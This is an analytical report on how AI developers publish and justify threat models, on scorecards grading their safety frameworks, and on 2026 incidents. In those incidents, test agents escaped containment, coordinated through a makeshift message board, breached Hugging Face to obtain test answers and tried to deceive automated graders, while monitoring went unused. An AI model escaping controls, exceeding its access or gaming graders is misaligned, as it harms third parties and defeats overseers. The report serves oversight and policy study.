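Developers give several reasons for keeping parts of a threat model private. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic listed legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Meta redacts its preparedness reports to protect trade secrets or comply with the law, and promises to explain its redactions as far as it safely can. Meta also omits the full steps of its threat scenarios while it works out "how to balance transparency and security".

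The most serious of these reasons is the danger of instructing attackers. They could use a detailed account of how to make a weapon or of a gap in a company's filters. Most of the marked redactions in Anthropic's chapter on known weapons concern safeguards. They remove, for example, details of who can use its models without filters and one entire route by which an attacker might get help.

But other publications on the same harm show how much a developer can safely say without giving instructions. OpenAI names the five stages that its biological tests cover, and Anthropic says how long a project would take and roughly how many questions an amateur would ask. Meta was a member of the Frontier Model Forum when the Forum published its list of tasks to test, which is more detailed than Meta's own biological scenarios. The list also suggests which methods suit which tasks, such as uplift studies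 for troubleshooting and expert testers for assessing ideas.

Publishing a ranking of the obstacles would be harder to justify, because it might show an attacker where to concentrate. Safety concerns cannot explain the lack of a threshold for catastrophic harm or a rough number of likely attackers, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from either.

Meta also leaves out the detailed steps of its loss-of-control scenarios, where there may be no human attacker to instruct. Anthropic publishes eight sabotage pathways and assesses the risk of each. Meta could justify keeping its monitoring secret on the grounds that a detailed description might end up in the training data of a future model, which could then use it, but this would not justify withholding the general course of events. Anthropic's August report goes further still on loss of control. *Making sense of the misalignment risk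 model* (2026) notes that the report formalises its threat model for misalignment but treats automated research and weapons less formally.

Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold training methods or the pace of internal research. Anthropic says it redacts such information when the public benefit would not justify disclosing it. Because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's, this reason needs an outside check more than the others do. It hardly applies to threat models for biological weapons, since the skill of likely attackers is not a trade secret.

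Some of the reasoning is missing because nobody has finished it, as Anthropic openly acknowledged for novel weapons. However, an unfinished threat model still affects decisions once a developer sets a threshold and declares its AI models to be below it. Publishing a draft would let specialists help complete the threat model.

### What outsiders can do with published reasoning

Publishing the reasoning behind safety assessments lets other researchers challenge it. Many assessments assume that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. Brent and McKelvey could dispute this assumption only because developers and researchers had stated it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that it gives a false sense of security, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who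 carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case in chemistry does not settle the matter for biology, and most novices in the 2026 laboratory trial failed even with the internet and AI.

Readers can also check threat models against records of real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. Such cases can show whether the people who try to misuse a model resemble the attackers in a threat model, but not how many people went undetected.

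Publishing the reasoning would probably not have exposed the most serious omission found so far. In February, Anthropic published a list of ways an attacker might get help from its models, including jailbreaks, stolen models and misuse of exemptions. The list left out the contractors who talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even the attackers described in the known-weapons threat model.

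Anthropic used another model to search the exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. An outsider could not have known from the February report that the filters were off, because finding such a gap requires access to the company's systems.

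### External reviewers

Anthropic's rules for external review are meant to provide some of that access. Under version 3.0, a reviewer receives the risk report with only legally necessary redactions and has 30 days to comment publicly. The review covers the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions are reasonable. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

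The policy requires such a review only when Anthropic has significantly redacted a report and the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research. GovAI objects that this condition is narrow. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request a review. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust did not request one for the August report and argues that it should next time.

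Anthropic has nevertheless invited reviews that its policy did not require. METR saw all the redacted text of the 2025 pilot, and METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the February risk report. METR published two versions of its review in May because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public report and a private supplement, which contained an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and details of a staff survey.

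METR's main objection to the threat model was that Anthropic's argument did not cover acceleration before full automation. In its summary, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to "fully automate" research, but its own threshold also covered models that dramatically accelerate research. A careful member of the public could have spotted this gap, but would have needed the private evidence METR had to consider whether research was speeding up.

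The review did not cover chemical and biological weapons. The assessment of Mythos 5.1 did, but its reviewers worked from public evidence. Anthropic has its best reason for secrecy in the weapons chapters, because publishing details could be dangerous. Outside readers therefore most need a reviewer with full access for those chapters.

For the August report, Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to check the draft section on misalignment for omissions and excessive redactions. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely when it could have given a less specific account. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not restore the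 incident.

Such a review can search more of a company's records than an outside team could read in 30 days. It cannot replace an outside team's review, because the section concerns whether Claude models are trustworthy, and if they were not, the review would be unreliable too.

### Disclosure to governments

Developers can give governments details that would be dangerous to publish. GovAI notes that Anthropic's risk reports appear to contain broadly the same information as the quarterly catastrophic risk reports required by California and the Safety and Security Reports required by the EU Code. Regulators may therefore see reasoning from other developers that the public does not. Meta also plans to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to Meta.

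Outside these legal channels, companies choose how fully to answer requests for information. After Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during tests, members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked the company for information. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and tests its review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones.

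## How independent reviewers have scored the threat models

Most independent reviewers cannot see a company's private records, so they judge what it has published. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, graded twelve developers' frameworks item by item in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute gives nine companies letter grades for their safety practices, including a grade for each company's framework. METR and several research groups compare frameworks without scoring them.

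### SaferAI's method and scores

SaferAI scores frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several of the researchers involved had helped write the proposal behind these criteria. The researchers score each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for exemplary treatment. A score of 25 per cent means that a framework partially addresses the point, and 50 per cent that it moderately addresses it. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

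The table gives the scores that bear most directly on threat models, which SaferAI calls risk models.

| Developer | Structured method for threat modelling | Threat models published | Thresholds and safeguards justified by threat models | Intolerable harm described | Harm paired with a probability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 33% |
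| G42 | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 24% |
| Meta | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
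| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Anthropic has the highest total, but Meta scores twice as much as Anthropic for its threat-modelling method and for publishing the results. This has little effect on the totals because threat modelling accounts for only a tenth of them (0.25 × 0.40), and publication for 4 per cent. If Meta had published perfect threat models, its total would have risen by only two points. Anthropic leads Meta by 13 points, 8.5 of which come from governance (0.25 × (49 − 15)).

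The frameworks score lowest on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine developers score zero for doing this before release, and the other three score 10 per cent or less. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework said its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a workstream for finding new categories, but version 2 dropped the workstream. Meta scores 63 per cent for looking after release, because it holds periodic threat-modelling exercises and allows for entirely new fields of risk.

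Few developers explain why they leave a risk out. OpenAI scores highest for this, at 50 per cent, while Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver score zero. Cohere said it excluded autonomous replication and nuclear risks because studies of them often lack clear threat models. It scored only 10 per cent, and SaferAI objects that Cohere does not say what would change its mind.

### One criterion in full

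To get full marks for publishing its threat models, a developer must:

- publish a threat model for every field of risk it considers, including those it did not prioritise, with dangerous details removed;
- justify its claim to have mapped the possible pathways systematically;
- publish its method, the experts it involved and a list of the scenarios it identified.

No framework meets this standard. Meta and xAI come closest, each scoring 50 per cent, but for different reasons. Meta's 2025 framework paired each catastrophic outcome with at least one short scenario and the abilities that would enable it, so a regulator checking for gaps would learn more from it than from xAI's. xAI described one pathway in more depth, breaking the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, which would tell a biosecurity specialist more than Meta's list.

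SaferAI gives Amazon 10 per cent. Amazon's weapons threshold describes a model that gives a non-expert enough interactive instruction to produce and deploy a weapon, but SaferAI wanted Amazon to set out the steps from the instruction to the harm. Amazon also promises to work with governments and other companies on threat modelling. SaferAI reads this as a promise to discuss which threats to consider, not to map how they would unfold.

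### Thresholds and the size of harm

SaferAI looks for an argument that each threshold, together with its safeguards, keeps the remaining risk tolerable, because a developer could publish good scenarios and still choose its thresholds arbitrarily. Google scores highest, at 50 per cent, mainly because it explains why the theft of certain models would be dangerous and bases its security recommendations on that danger. No developer shows in advance that its safeguards would be enough.

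Such an argument needs a definition of tolerable risk. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. All twelve developers score zero for setting such a fully numerical limit. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not state what probability of that harm it would accept. Meta gives no figures, but it scores higher than OpenAI for describing intolerable harm because a description in words can earn points on that criterion.

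The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks with international risk-management standards and reaches a similar conclusion. Developers often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm.

SaferAI had already pointed out these gaps when it released its first ratings. The accompanying paper, *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, criticised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for having no defined risk tolerance, no quantitative risk assessment and no systematic way of identifying risks.

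Developers may not yet know how to do all of this. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would score 75 per cent on governance but only 49 per cent on threat modelling and 23 per cent on setting a risk tolerance. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems and that the science is unsettled. But developers can list their scenarios and explain what they left out without any new science.

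### How far to trust the scores

The biggest limitation of SaferAI's ratings for threat models is that they cover only the frameworks, while much of the reasoning about threats is in other documents, such as system cards and research papers. Its first ratings, in 2024, also covered those documents. SaferAI narrowed the scope because a framework is a formal commitment, and because companies that publish more would otherwise have an advantage. Under the narrower rules, Anthropic would get no credit for publishing threat models in its risk reports, while Meta gets credit for scenarios one or two sentences long.

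SaferAI checks whether a developer describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a detailed framework with a threshold set far too high can score the same as one with a sensible threshold. The score also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its commitments. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

Some individual marks are questionable:

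- Amazon gets 25 per cent for numerical thresholds because researchers could measure "material uplift" in a trial, although Amazon sets no figure. OpenAI gets the same mark and does set one, a fivefold increase in the pace of progress.
- SaferAI criticises Amazon for omitting nuclear and radiological risks, but Amazon's CBRN threshold covers both.
- SaferAI's summary of NVIDIA praises a "robust risk modeling methodology" and then lists a lack of risk modelling as a weakness. NVIDIA's score for method is zero.
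- The summary of Google praises it for naming three governance councils, which SaferAI's own comparison of versions shows that Google had removed.

These slips do not change the overall pattern, since almost every score on threat models is low, but they make a one-point gap, such as Meta's lead over Google, uninformative. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Its involvement does not seem to have raised G42's score on threat modelling, which was 15 per cent.

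### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts in AI and its governance to grade evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. This makes its index more recent than SaferAI's study. For safety frameworks, the panel gave the following grades:

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
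| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The framework grade covers four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's four groups. But the panel members choose their own weights, their individual grades are confidential, and the institute publishes only the average, so readers can't work out a separate grade for threat models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D− without publishing a framework, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

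In its written comments, the Future of Life Institute commends Meta for giving more detail on risk identification and threat modelling. It urges OpenAI, Google and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. In the December 2025 edition, it had named transparent threat modelling among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

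The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. A company's grade might therefore stay the same if it improved its threat models but weakened its promises.

Companies can answer a survey from the institute before it publishes its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did so, but only nine of the 34 questions concern safety practices, frameworks and teams. SaferAI objects when developers judge risk relative to competitors, because standards could then fall across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

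### Where reviewers disagree

SaferAI gave Meta's 2025 framework 21 per cent and Google's 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, and the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index also put Google ahead. SaferAI explains that the other two count research and model cards, while its own score counts only commitments in the framework. Meta's framework was more explicit about threat modelling, and Google's used more discretionary wording.

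METR and SaferAI reviewed the same twelve companies' frameworks. METR records which elements the policies have in common, while SaferAI grades how well each framework handles them, so a framework can include an element METR counts and still score poorly with SaferAI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. SaferAI gave eight developers 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds, and gave no developer more than 50 per cent for its policy on halting development.

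Reviewers also differ over Google's cyber threshold in version 3.0. SaferAI lowered Google's marks because this version dropped the previous version's numerical benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues classify the same threshold as outcome-based and note that it states a baseline, a world without generative AI. They classify OpenAI's two cyber thresholds as capability-based, with no stated baseline. Both assessments of Google are correct because it chose a useful unit, expected harm, but gave no amount.

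*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems, which allows the risk creep described earlier. This criticism fits Microsoft's framework and Meta's 2025 one, whose baselines can include existing AI models, but not Google's version 3.0. The paper's second criticism, which applies more widely, is that developers often don't specify whether they are assessing a model used by a novice or an expert. Tests that leave out expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

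### Putting a number on a threshold

Anterola and colleagues also propose a way to fill the gap that SaferAI found in the treatment of harm. They want all developers to share a minimum threshold that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks, they calculate the harm from each attack pathway:

expected annual harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the results for all pathways. If an attack has several stages, its probability of success is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

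Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a three-stage attack, each stage has a 20 per cent chance of success, and each successful attack costs $1 million. The expected harm is $80 million (10,000 × 0.2³ × $1 million). If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success at one stage, the harm rises to $320 million, so the model adds $240 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Restricting access to trusted users lowers the figure, and letting anyone download the model can raise it.

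The formula is simple, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The researchers' figures for individual pathways and release conditions are illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. This supports the view that developers leave out probabilities partly because the scientific evidence is insufficient.

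### Which scores are out of date

SaferAI finished its assessment before most of the 2026 revisions, so many of its scores apply to earlier versions of the frameworks. The last column of the table contains inferences from the revised texts, not new scores.

| Developer | Version SaferAI scored | What has changed | Likely effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Risk reports must state how the company selects threat models; the promise to pause is weaker | Higher for identifying risks, lower for halting development |
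| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Nothing; this version is still in force | None |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Misalignment now comes under the rules for accepting risk | Slightly higher for risk tolerance |
| Meta | February 2025 | Loss of control and numerical test limits added | Higher for coverage and for numerical thresholds, where it had zero |
| xAI | August 2025 | The biological steps and numerical limits are gone | Lower for published threat models |

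The Future of Life Institute's grades are more current, but they don't cover xAI's framework of 30 June or version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which both came out after the cut-off. Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 but quoted version 3.0 of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, which the companies had already revised.

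## Whether the listed scenarios covered the agent breaches of 2026

Reviewers can judge how well a developer describes threats, but only real events can test whether it described the right ones. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The breaches

OpenAI has published the fullest account. In July, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran as agents, working through many steps with software tools. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report.

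| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that stopping it is not necessary |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents knock out an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
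| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, and METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

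The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group of 198. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

Much less is public about the other cases. Constantin reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) adds that Meta disclosed a similar breach by a model in development in early August. Meta attributed it to a configuration error by an independent testing company.

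### Three kinds of failure

A framework can fail to prevent such an event in three ways:

- Missing scenario: the developer never described the danger.
- No trigger: the developer described the danger but did not tie any safeguard to it, or tied the safeguard to a different stage of a model's life.
- Safeguard not applied: the framework required a safeguard and the developer did not use it.

A developer can fix a missing scenario with better threat modelling and a missing trigger with a new threshold, but rewriting a rule will not help much if the developer ignored it.

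### What OpenAI's framework covered

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework described part of what happened. Its cybersecurity entry mentions a model that acts alone for long periods and escapes its sandbox or monitoring. It does not describe many copies of a model pooling their discoveries, or an outside company as the victim of a test. OpenAI's second framework listed loss of control about six weeks before the breach.

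Most of the safeguards applied at stages other than testing. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach Critical capability, whether or not it plans to release them. The research model was still in testing and had no release date, so a High rating would have restricted it very little.

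This gap matters at the testing stage because a developer may run a model in its most dangerous form before knowing which safeguards it needs. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters and instructions that its customers' versions have. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

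OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the July tests. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated them. A better list of scenarios might have helped staff recognise the message board as a threat, but they would still have needed clear instructions on when to stop a test.

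### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The High entry for cybersecurity also calls for protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. In February 2026, after OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, critics first accused the company of omitting these protections. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

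Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the argument resumed after the July breach. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the risk at the High level. But the safeguards in the same entry do not repeat this condition. The condition is also hard to apply, because long-range autonomy is only a Research Category and so has no threshold. Outsiders therefore have no stated standard for checking OpenAI's judgement that a model lacks it.

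The July evidence favours Johnson on this point. The agents pursued their aim for days, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. But the agents left notes for one another and continued each other's work, so the group may have kept up an operation that no single agent could have. The framework does not make clear whether what hundreds of cooperating copies achieve counts as the ability of one model.

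Even if OpenAI conceded autonomy, it could argue that a test is not large-scale internal use. Only a few employees used the research model. OpenAI's August post on pacing development distinguishes "internal deployments", on which the company had concentrated its monitoring, from other runs in which models use tools. Critics could answer that running 1,200 agents is large-scale use by any ordinary standard. The framework's wording does not settle the question.

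Three critics, Johnson, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the research model appeared to have reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. The agents had found and used previously unknown flaws without human direction. OpenAI later reported that the incident showed agents can attack "hardened production environments".

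Johnson acknowledged room for doubt. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it might require deeper control over a computer than the agents demonstrated. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but did not publicly rate any model Critical until Astra in September.

For OpenAI, the evidence best supports the "no trigger" explanation. The company had described an escape from its controls, but most of its safeguards did not apply to a model under test. OpenAI failed to apply a required safeguard only in either of two cases. In the first, the test counted as large-scale internal use, and the autonomy condition was met or did not apply. In the second, the model was Critical and OpenAI should have recognised this sooner. Both cases are arguable but not established.

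### The frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when the company disclosed its breaches. The policy's sabotage threshold applies only to a system that is heavily relied on, has wide access and has some ability to hide its actions. A model that enters a third party's network during a badly configured test might meet none of these conditions, so the policy's thresholds appear not to cover this scenario. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers cyber offence and loss of control, so the company may have considered such a case there.

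Meta's framework of April 2026 does list a similar danger among its emerging outcomes, an AI system that gets beyond the boundaries its developer set. But emerging outcomes do not affect a model's rating, so this is another scenario without a trigger. Meta's main loss-of-control outcomes would probably not cover the breaches either, because Meta reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which people cannot feasibly regain it.

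Version 3.1 of Google's framework would only partly cover such a breach by one of its own models. Its cyber level concerns misuse by people, and its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness concerns a model that can evade oversight. A model that openly attacked the wrong target might reach neither level.

This emphasis on concealment also fits the OpenAI case poorly. The agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents were also pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, though by means it had not authorised, so a threat model built around a hidden goal could miss this behaviour.

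The configuration errors make the Anthropic and Meta cases harder to classify. Testers who connect a model to the internet by mistake have failed to apply a protection they intended to use, but it is not clear that either company's framework, as opposed to its ordinary security rules, required that protection. The model may also not have known that it had left the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents did recognise that they were attacking an outside company without permission. Several refused to take part, while others continued.

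### What developers changed

OpenAI has changed its security practice more than its stated threat models. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). If the most serious kind of alert goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

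This rule works much like a capability threshold that applies during testing, which the framework lacked in July. However, OpenAI announced the rule in blog posts and a technical report, and defines the threshold by comparison with one of its own models. Readers cannot tell which ability makes monitoring necessary or how the requirement would change as models improve. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026).

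The clearest change to a stated threat model is in OpenAI's technical report, which advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are constrained by human limits on attention and coordination. The company expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately. *Path to Astra*, published days later, added unauthorised action by the model itself as a danger during development. Together, these documents describe the July events much better than the Preparedness Framework does.

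On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. Read literally, they might not cover a test run after training, such as the one in July.

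OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is broader and covers containment during research as well as deployment, so OpenAI's public account of its risk management now includes the stage when the breach occurred. It also has a section on incident response and disclosure. But the Preparedness Framework still has no threshold for long-range autonomy, and the dispute over misalignment safeguards is unresolved.

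Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and Meta's second version dates from April, so neither can be a response to the later disclosures. Anthropic's August risk report set out its threat model for misalignment more formally, but this does not show that the breaches prompted the change.

### Whether the harms were too small to count

Defenders could reply that the frameworks were never meant to prevent events like these. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, ordinary security rules should deal with such incidents, and listing every testing accident in a framework would distract from catastrophes.

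The reply explains why no developer listed the theft of test answers as a catastrophic outcome, but it is a less convincing reason for having no safeguard against an escape during testing. The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and agents with a more destructive aim could have used it to do much more damage.

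Capability thresholds are also supposed to take effect before severe harm occurs. OpenAI's framework treats an escape from the company's controls as a danger in itself. OpenAI did not know for nine days after the first intrusion on 11 July that its agents had broken into another company.

Small incidents can also provide some of the evidence that developers have lacked, just as aviation regulators learn from near misses. OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot", but also describes it as an outlier that involved impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their work. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often other models would do the same. A developer could still use the case to test its threat model by varying the difficulty of the tasks and the time allowed in a secure copy of the environment, and recording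 when agents begin to leave their assigned work.
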